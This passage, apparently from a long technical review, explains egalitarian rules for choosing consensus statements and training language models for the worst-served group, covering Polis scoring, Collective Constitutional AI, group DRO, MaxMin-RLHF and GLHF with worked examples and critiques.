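The team took the minimum over 19 segments, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Each person belongs to six of them, so the team in effect applied the worst-off-group rule to six partitions at once. It did not check combinations of traits. Dividing Republicans by race, for instance, would produce at least one subgroup whose support for the vaccine guidelines was 72% or less.

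Some of the gap between overall and lowest support is probably chance. Each segment had at least 100 people, and for a group of 100 with true support of 75%, the typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points. The lowest of 19 such figures will tend to understate that group's true support. But chance is unlikely to explain the gender gap on medical advice, where 80% of men and 70% of women were supportive, because each group made up about half the sample.

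The guidelines had broad support, even on vaccines, but this doesn't show that ranking by lowest support was the reason. The project didn't build a comparison set from the answers with the highest overall approval, and people revised the clauses after the ranking. The gap of only 5 or 6 points between overall and lowest support suggests that ranking by overall approval might have produced much the same guidelines.

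The divisions were deeper in the peacebuilding project of April to July 2024, where Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. They defined three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Using only two sides would have risked marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. The organisers expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn people away to balance the numbers. Max-min agreement suited this aim because higher turnout from one side does not in itself change that side's approval rate.

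Each side first held a separate dialogue about its values, its hopes and the "red lines" it would not cross or let others cross. Some of these matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza named calls for forced displacement as a red line, and Israeli Jews had separately ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results to build trust before about 120 people from all three sides joined a common dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. Israelis and Palestinians jointly reviewed the questions, the statements the language model had distilled, and the results.

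When Konya and colleagues shortlisted participants' statements, they found a weakness in using the minimum. If the groups include many segments by age, gender, religiosity and so on, a statement that bridges the main conflict can fail because the model predicts low agreement in a single subgroup, perhaps wrongly. Suppose each group has an independent 5% chance of a prediction error large enough to make a good statement fail. With three groups, the statement would fail 14% of the time; with 19, it would fail 62% of the time. Real segments overlap, so their errors are not independent and the increase would be smaller. To address this weakness, the team added a second shortlist, using a method adapted from Community Notes, the feature on X that attaches crowd-written context to posts.

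In the final vote, participants said whether they agreed with each statement and ranked the statements by preference. The ranks below come from an instant-runoff count that gave each side equal weight.

| Statement | Lowest agreement on any side | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
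| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 4 |
| International coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| **To residents of the region** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
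| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

Agreement of at least 84% on every side is a striking result for a joint text written during a war. However, the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the organisers do not present them as representative of Israelis or Palestinians. To avoid deepening divisions, the organisers did not publish separate figures for each side, so outsiders cannot check which statements would have ranked highest by overall approval.

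Approval rates don't measure how highly people rank a demand. If the group had needed to send world leaders a single demand, max-min agreement would have selected the inclusion of civil society, which came fourth in the ranked vote, well behind the ceasefire and hostage release, which came first by a wide margin. Another ranking score, which gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second and so on, put the ceasefire and hostage release at 0.88 out of 1 and no other demand above 0.33. Differences of a few percentage points in minimum agreement are also unreliable in a group this small. If the sides had been equal in size, with about 40 members each, a single vote would have moved a side's rate by 2.5 percentage points.

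### Choosing principles for a language model

Polis's score has helped select the principles used to train a language model. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to prefer responses that follow them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew such a list from the public in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals in Polis. After the team removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and offensive statements, 275 remained.

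The voting data produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. Huang and colleagues went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles. They chose the cut-off to keep the two constitutions comparable and the training stable, not because they had decided how much agreement a principle should need, so a longer existing constitution would have led them to include principles with less agreement.

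The process was stricter than "a kind of rule by the majority", which is how *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it. Because no approval rate can exceed 1, a product of 0.723 requires estimated approval of at least 72.3% in each of the two groups and, given the groups' sizes, roughly 82% of participants overall. A statement with 85% overall approval would still have failed if only 65% of the smaller group had approved it. The description is still partly right, because a principle could pass even if more than a quarter of one group objected, and people whose shared view did not form a separate opinion group had no special protection.

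Two opposing statements were excluded because they had too little agreement across the groups. One would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights and preferences, and the other would have had it put individual liberty and responsibility ahead of collective welfare. Excluding both leaves the question open, since a chatbot may still have to answer users who raise it. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left the model to handle any conflicts.

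For most statements, multiplying approval across groups may have made little difference. The team measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passes. When views are this one-sided, overall approval and group-aware consensus will often select the same statements.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which include age and disability. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge, mathematics and people's ratings of helpfulness, while the Anthropic model scored slightly better on harmlessness. Because the experiment compared only the content of two constitutions, it did not test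 group-aware consensus as a selection rule. That would take a third model trained on the principles with the highest overall approval.

### Do these scores reward vague wording?

Any rule that looks for agreement across groups may favour statements too vague to object to. Konya and colleagues raise this concern about their own peacebuilding work, noting that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones. Some of the public's principles for the chatbot are similarly vague. One asks for the response with "the most good qualities", and another for the one that is "most worthwhile". In the medical guidelines, 80% of participants supported advice on a healthy lifestyle, but only 64% supported a clause, added after doctors' feedback, that ranked types of medical evidence by trustworthiness.

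Examples like these are easy to find on either side. The peacebuilders' demand for an end to occupation was neither empty nor vague, and it still had 84% agreement on every side. A more systematic test comes from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, which defines ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies in particular cases. Raters judge whether the text permits or prohibits each case. If $\bar{x}_c$ is their average judgment on case $c$, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the ambiguity of a text over $m$ cases is

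$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}4\,\bar{x}_c(1-\bar{x}_c).$$

An ambiguity score of 0 means all raters agree on every case, and a score of 1 means their judgments are evenly balanced on every case. A text that neither permits nor prohibits a case counts as 0.5 on that case, so a platitude with no practical implications also scores high.

The researchers measured ambiguity by having language models invent the cases and act as the raters. They applied this measure to statements from four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about Austrian climate policy, on consumption, housing and energy. For each statement, they compared ambiguity with the lower of the two opinion groups' approval rates. If vagueness helped statements win support in both groups, the two measures should have risen together. None of the conversations showed a stable positive relationship, whatever minimum level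 of participation the researchers required. In the energy conversation, the correlation was negative, between −0.14 and −0.30 across participation thresholds that included the one used for the main analysis.

This is evidence against a strong tendency to reward ambiguity, but a weaker one is still possible. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores. If the measure is equally noisy on Polis statements, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and minimum approval would be measured as about 0.14, which is hard to distinguish from zero with the 63 to 133 statements in each main comparison. The study also scored machine translations of the statements and did not control for features such as length.

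A statement can also be bland, which worries Konya and colleagues, without being ambiguous. "The AI should not endorse torture" is clear about what it rules out, but hardly anyone would disagree with it. Such a statement can score well on both ambiguity and minimum approval without helping to settle a live dispute.

The study also examined statements written by the Habermas Machine, using agreement ratings from groups that began with people on both sides of the question. More ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the share of people who disagreed changed little. A score based on yes-or-no votes misses much of this loss of strong agreement, because slight and strong agreement both count as a yes. If the same worst-off-group rule used average ratings instead, a drop from strong to slight agreement would lower a group's score,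 and the more ambiguous statement would be less likely to win.

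## Training a language model for its worst-served group

The search methods of Blair and Larson look for wording that suits the least satisfied participant, but they leave the language model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to write drafts that serve the worst-off group better.

Most methods for training a language model for its worst-served group come from research on image classifiers and chatbots. They improve results for that group, but many measure prediction error rather than people's approval of a statement, and some give each group its own answer, when a consensus statement has to be shared by all of them.

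### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. A low average can hide failure on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water. A model that relies on the background can do well on average, but it fails on waterbirds shown on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training photos.

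Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever predefined group currently has the highest loss. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

This is the worst-off-group rule with low loss in place of high approval. Each training example is labeled with its group, but the finished model receives no group labels, so one model has to work for everyone.

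The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to optimise directly. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as a game between the model and a set of group weights $q_g$, which are never negative and sum to 1:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two problems are equivalent because, for any fixed model, the weighted sum is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Training alternates between the two sides of the game. The weights change by a multiplicative update with step size $\eta$,

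$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

and the model then adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, with each group's examples counting in proportion to the group's weight.

Here are two updates for three groups with $\eta=1$. The losses are invented and the weights are rounded.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
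| Loss before the first update | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weight after the first update | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Loss before the second update | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight after the second update | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The first update multiplies C's weight by $e^{0.9}\approx 2.46$ and A's by $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$, then rescales all three weights to sum to 1. With more weight on C, training lowers C's loss to 0.6, while A's rises to 0.3. C's weight grows again in the next update because its loss is still the highest. The published algorithm samples one example at a time and updates only that example's group, but it also shifts weight toward groups with higher loss.

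A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, this worked nearly as well as group DRO on photographs. But on a language task, where the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy in the worst group was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. A group's size is a poor predictor of whether it needs help, since some small groups are easy to learn.

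### Memorised examples and conflicting preferences

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the highest group loss no longer favours a different model from minimising the average loss. When the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos, group DRO with standard settings reached 100% accuracy in the worst group during training but only 41.1% on new photos, the same as ordinary training.

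The remedy is stronger regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much heavier penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on new photos in the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

Small groups need a further correction because a model's performance on a few training examples is a less reliable guide to its performance on new ones. In the bird data, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photos than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant they tune. With $C=2$, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 5,600 gets 0.03. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy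 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, the correction was too large, and smaller groups gained at the expense of larger ones.

Every bird photo has a correct label, so a good enough model could serve all groups at once, but a single prediction about preferences can't fit groups that disagree. Suppose 80% of group A prefer statement X to statement Y, but only 30% of group B do, and one model must predict the probability that a person prefers X. With the usual logarithmic loss, ordinary training on 90 people from A and 10 from B gives a prediction of 0.75. Worst-group training gives 0.5, regardless of group size. The prediction would also be 0.5 if everyone were indifferent, so it doesn't help a writer find a text that both groups could accept.

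### Opinions from five countries

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to language models. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x_g$ from group $g$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

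$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as training makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. Group Robust Preference Optimization averages this loss within each group and minimises the highest average.

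At each step, the algorithm picks a group with probability $N_g/N$, where $N_g$ is the number of the $N$ pairs that belong to the group, and draws one pair from it. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell N/N_g}$ and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the model, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight times $N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being picked less often. If the loss is convex, as when training changes only the model's last layer, the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

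Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They used survey questions from a dataset that gives the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Nigeria contributed 572 data points, Egypt 570, India 376, China 309 and Japan 712, so $N/N_g$ would be 8.2 for China and 3.6 for Japan. The test used a squared-loss variant that is less prone to overconfidence.

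Over five runs, robust training gave the worst-performing country lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training, and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm put extra weight on the second and fifth groups, which the model had already performed poorly on before this stage. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so the worst-served groups were not simply the smallest.

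Each prompt in this test named the country, so the model could give one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. It could serve one country better without giving the other an answer it disliked. A consensus statement, however, is a single text for every group. The test shows that adaptive weights can help a model learn the views of several groups, but not that they help it reconcile those views.

The training pairs also removed disagreement within countries. The dataset gave the percentage of each country that chose each answer, but Ramesh and colleagues always used the most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. If 40% of a country chose answer A, 35% B and 25% C, then A was the preferred response in every pair, and the 60% who chose something else had no influence. The method therefore protected the largest bloc in the worst-off country. Sampling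 preferred answers in proportion to the percentages would have kept the minorities in the data, though averaging within the country would still have diluted their influence.

Even with such data, the group with the highest loss may not be the one the model serves worst. If a group splits evenly over a pair of responses, its logarithmic loss on that pair cannot fall below about 0.69, while a united group's loss can approach zero. A robust algorithm may therefore keep adding weight to a divided group whose views the model already predicts as well as possible.

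Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn. But equal data can still produce unequal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the same training budget improved alignment more for Democrats than for Republicans, and more for women than for men, on all four base models tested. *TPO* (2026) extends the robust approach to guard against shifts in preferences and prompts as well as in the weights on groups.

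### One model for every group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a single model for groups with different preferences, which is closer to writing a consensus statement. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains a language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

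Standard RLHF uses one reward model for everybody, which in effect averages the groups' preferences. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group in which 80% prefer response X to Y, and 10% belong to a group in which 20% do. The pooled figure is 74%, which is 6 points from the larger group's figure and 54 points from the smaller group's. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. Write $\phi^*$ for the parameters of the pooled reward model, $\phi_u^*$ for those of a model fitted to group $u$ alone, and $\eta_u$ for the group's share of the data. Then

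$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the text features that the reward model uses. The bound is highest for small, distinctive groups. A second bound applies to the language model: training on the pooled reward leaves it short of a model trained for group $u$ alone, again by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$.

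This impossibility result from Chakraborty and colleagues rules out less than its name suggests. Each group's benchmark is a model made for that group alone. When groups want incompatible things, every shared model falls short of some group's benchmark, even a model trained to help the worst-off group. The theorem shows that a pooled reward misrepresents small groups, but it doesn't show that another shared model could satisfy them.

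*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when subpopulations disagree. In the example, a pooled preference of 74% for X corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx 1.046$. In the standard formula for the trained model, the odds of writing X instead of Y rise by a factor of $e^{1.046/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 35,000, so a model that began with even odds would almost never write Y.

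MaxMin-RLHF first groups people by their preferences. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the main experiments, GPT-4 played 60 users from two groups, and the procedure sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. The researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) groups training conversations instead of people. It sorts them into two groups so that the model's rewards differ as much as possible between the groups, and then penalises the difference.

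MaxMin-RLHF uses a reward model for each subpopulation. It repeatedly finds the subpopulation with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise that reward. Group DRO instead shifts its group weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which always switched to the worst group, was unstable in some settings.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify this objective with an egalitarian principle, for which they cite the economist Amartya Sen. They state the principle as maximising the minimum utility of "all individuals". Their formula, however, takes the minimum over subpopulations, so it protects an unhappy member of a fairly satisfied subpopulation no more than it protects the five dissenters in group A.

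The experiments confirm the problem with a single reward model. When the two groups supplied equal data, the pooled reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the data ratio was 10 to 1, accuracy was 71.6% for the larger group and 42.0% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained the language model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win rates for both groups in each of three pairs. In the last column, the second group is the small one.

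| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal data | One reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF is about 10 to 15 points better for the small group than a single reward model trained on imbalanced data. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, five of the six gains are 3 points or less, and the standard error of a win rate on 50 prompts is about 7 points.

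The groups' wishes were also compatible in Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment on film reviews. One group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. A political dispute in which one side's gain is the other's loss would be a harder test.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. In its version of the film-review test, the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's, because a separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. The paper's alternative learns features common to all groups from the whole dataset and keeps only the final weights separate for each group. With a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for training on the true rewards.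 On mathematics problems, it did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority made up 10% of the data or less, and worse at 15% and 20%.

### Overlapping groups and each group's own best

People belong to many groups at once, such as an age group, a gender and an occupation. Training separately for every combination of ten traits could require 1,024 models, most with very little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this with a method called GLHF. It keeps a lottery for each group, which gives every possible response a probability. A user receives a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all their groups, and one choice by that user updates all of those groups.

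Brodkey and colleagues also change the standard of success. They measure a group's distortion, which is the average utility the group would get from its own best fixed lottery divided by the utility it actually gets. A value of 1 means that the group does as well as under that lottery, and a higher value means that it does worse. With enough data, and if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, GLHF keeps the distortion of every group at or below

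$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ now measures how reliably people choose the response with higher utility. The bound is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.07 at $\beta=4$. It gets weaker as choices become more reliable because perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about how strongly a person prefers one response to another.

One test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, who were placed in six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each method learned from a single simulated choice per person, and the researchers measured utility with held-out ratings. Another test used a language model's ratings of six answers to a science question. The table gives the average distortion of the worst group. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an existing method, looks for one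 lottery that no other lottery beats across the whole population.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with overlapping groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst group gets about 93% of the utility of its best lottery, compared with 78% at 1.28. Most of this gain comes from giving different people different coffees. The first two rows use the same learning method, so the drop from 1.25 to 1.08 measures the benefit of group-specific answers, which a consensus statement cannot provide. Serving coffees at random also beat both methods that learned one lottery for everyone, so a shared lottery can treat the worst group better than those methods did. Brodkey and colleagues did not train one for that purpose.

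The distortion standard can also apply to a shared text, and it can disagree with the worst-off-group rule. Suppose group A's average approval is 0.9 for statement X and 0.5 for Y, while group C's is 0.30 for X and 0.35 for Y. The worst-off-group rule picks Y because its lowest average is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for X. Distortion favors X. Under Y, A gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, while under X, C gets 0.30 when it could have had 0.35, a ratio of only 1.17. Comparing each group with its own best option prevents a group that dislikes every statement from deciding the result over a tiny difference.

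Developers can also apply these rules earlier, when they decide whose opinions to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that an AI system guesses most people's preferences and that the developer can collect human answers for only some comparisons. They score how accurately the training data represent each simulated person, then combine the scores with a welfare formula like the one Bakker and colleagues used, with $\rho$ in place of $1-\alpha$. They collect the next human answer where it adds the most welfare.

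The formula combines individual and group priorities. A person with accuracy score $U$ has a priority of $w(U+0.5)^{\rho-1}$, which is multiplied by the expected improvement. The weight $w$ is twice as high for members of a chosen target group. At $\rho=-5$, the setting used, a person outside the target group with a score of 0.6 has a priority of 0.56, while a target-group member with a score of 0.8 has a priority of 0.41. When $\rho$ is low enough, the group weights stop mattering and the allocation depends only on who is worst represented. With human answers for 20% of comparisons, the $\rho=-5$ setting closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI guesses alone and training on true answers alone. Better predictions would help any rule for choosing a statement, but they don't settle which rule to use.

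### Objectives for one shared statement

A developer can turn each selection rule into a reward for training a model $\pi$ to write consensus statements. Let $x$ be a question together with the participants' opinions, $s$ the statement the model writes, and $\bar u_g$ the average predicted approval in group $g$.

| Rule | Reward $R(x,s)$ for one statement |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x,s)$ |
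| Worst-off participant | $\min_i u_i(x,s)$ |
| Worst-off group | $\min_g \bar u_g(x,s)$ |

Training then maximises the expected reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,s)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here the minimum applies to each statement before any averaging over statements. MaxMin-RLHF instead averages each group's reward over many prompts and responses, then takes the lowest average. This difference in order can change what the model learns to write.

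In the example of 100 participants, a model might write S1 with probability 5/11 and S2 with probability 6/11. The expected approval is then 0.46 for the five dissenters and the members of group C, and higher for everyone else. S3 gives everyone 0.40, so an objective based on the lowest expected approval favours the mixture. But the participants receive only one statement. If it is S1, the members of C approve at 0.3, and if it is S2, the five dissenters approve at 0.1. The lowest approval therefore averages 0.19, so an objective that takes the minimum for each statement before averaging favours S3, as the worst-off-participant rule requires. If the parties are groups A, B and C instead of individual participants, S2 is favoured whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging.

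Averaging over questions can hide losses in a similar way. Suppose a model's statements get approval of 0.9 from one group and 0.1 from another on one question, and the reverse on the next. Both groups average 0.5, so the model scores higher than one that gets 0.45 from both groups each time. A developer of a general chatbot might accept this trade, but when people meet to settle a single question, the group that loses gets no later statement to make up for it.

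The rewards in the table give each statement a single number, so standard reinforcement learning can maximise them without a game over group weights. The worst-off-participant reward also works when the groups change from one deliberation to the next, whereas Group DRO needs the same groups to recur because it builds up each group's weight over many examples. A system trained on British local disputes one day and Israeli-Palestinian dialogue the next may have no common set of groups to weight.

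Both egalitarian rewards depend on how strongly people approve, which pairwise choices don't measure. Halpern and colleagues add that, with one choice per person, an even split between X and Y could mean that nearly everyone is indifferent or that two camps each detest the other's choice. More detailed questions can distinguish these cases.

Errors in predicted approval probably matter more in training than in selection. Selecting from 16 drafts can at worst yield the draft whose approval the reward model overestimates most, but thousands of training steps can shift the language model towards any wording that the reward model overrates. Developers would therefore need to check the trained model's statements with real participants, as Bakker and colleagues did for selected drafts.

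*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes 4,500 steps of reinforcement learning for a model that writes consensus statements. The aim is to preserve a statement's meaning when someone has planted instructions in the input to manipulate the model, and part of the reward depends on whether the statement matches the majority's position. Replacing that part with either minimum in the table would directly test egalitarian training on shared statements, which none of the training experiments above does.

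## How the groups are defined

The worst-off-group rule can't select a statement until someone has divided the participants into groups. In the example of 100 participants, a different division could change which statement wins. Organisers can sort people by traits chosen in advance, or let software compute groups from votes or other preference data. They can also do without groups and place everyone on a learned axis of disagreement.

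| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits fixed in advance (Remesh) | Each participant's age, nationality, religion and so on | The chosen traits follow the disagreement that matters | Organisers, before anyone votes |
| Opinion groups from votes (Polis) | Many votes on the same statements | A few clusters describe the participants well | The software's designers, and the people who write and moderate the statements |
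| Groups inferred from preference data | Several past ratings or choices from each person | A few types of person explain most differences | Researchers, who usually set the number of groups |
| Learned axis (Community Notes) | Ratings of the same items by many people | Most disagreement runs along one line | The model's designers |

Traits are the easiest of these to explain. In the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, anyone could see which of the three sides a participant belonged to, and the sides existed before the first vote. But organisers who use traits have to guess where people will disagree. Grouping participants in a debate about Uber by age and gender, for example, could have missed the division between Uber's supporters and opponents that Polis found when it ran such a debate.

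### How Polis computes opinion groups

The Polis procedure, as Small and colleagues describe it, starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" vote counts as +1, a "disagree" vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because most people see only some of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of that statement's votes, so if 80 people agreed and 20 disagreed, everyone who didn't vote on it gets 0.6. Polis leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

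Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the table to two dimensions, so each participant becomes a point on a map. It subtracts each column's average and finds the direction along which participants differ most. The second direction, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The filled-in votes become zeros when PCA subtracts the averages, which pulls people with few votes towards the centre. To offset this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that participant $p$ voted on. Someone who voted on 10 of 100 statements, chosen at random, would on average land at a tenth of their full distance from the centre. The correction raises this to about a third.

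Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the points into groups. It places $k$ centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis first forms 100 small clusters, mainly to save computation, and then combines them into two to five groups.

To choose between these four results, Polis uses the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

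$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for a point far from any other group and close to 0 for a point on a border. Polis picks the number of groups with the best overall score. While votes are still arriving, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

The 2015 Uber conversation in Taiwan had 1,238 participants and 98 statements after filtering. The first axis of the map accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes and separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, who became the two opinion groups. The second axis accounted for 6.2% and mostly reflected attitudes to regulation. The remaining 72% had no influence on the groups. It surely included some noise, but also any further disagreement among participants.

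The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no single right way to find opinion groups. It describes k-means as an old method that can detect only limited kinds of pattern but gives results that are fairly predictable and easy to interpret. The project's separate page, *Opinion Group*, adds that organisers could instead define groups by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements.

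### Why a view held by few people may leave no trace

PCA favours disagreements that divide people evenly. Suppose a share $p$ of the participants vote one way on $m$ statements and everyone else votes the other way. The variance along that division is

$$4p(1-p)\,m.$$

For two equal camps this is $m$, and for a group of 5% it is $0.19m$. The small group would have to differ from everyone else on more than five times as many statements to produce an equally strong axis. Since the map has only two axes, two larger disagreements are enough to keep the small group's view off it. The map then places its members near people they agree with on other matters.

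K-means can also merge a small group into a larger neighbour, even when the small group is visible on the map. Polis allows at most five groups and uses the silhouette score to choose the number. That score is an average over all points, so fitting a few points better has little effect on the choice.

The way Polis distributes statements adds to the problem. After each vote, it picks the next statement at random, and a statement's odds rise with the square of its estimated agreement rate. All else being equal, a statement with 10% agreement is 1/64 as likely to be picked as one with 80%. New statements get a temporary boost, as do statements that help to place people on the map. Even so, statements that only a small group likes may collect few votes, and Polis fills in the missing votes with averages.

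The group's votes still count towards the approval rates of whichever opinion groups its members end up in. But this leaves them in the same position as the five dissenters in group A, whose low approval barely lowered group A's average.

### How much depends on one partition

Blair and colleagues tested the Polis score on surveys from the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections. Voters in these surveys could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2007 survey has complete answers from 2,836 voters on 12 candidates, so missing votes cannot explain its results.

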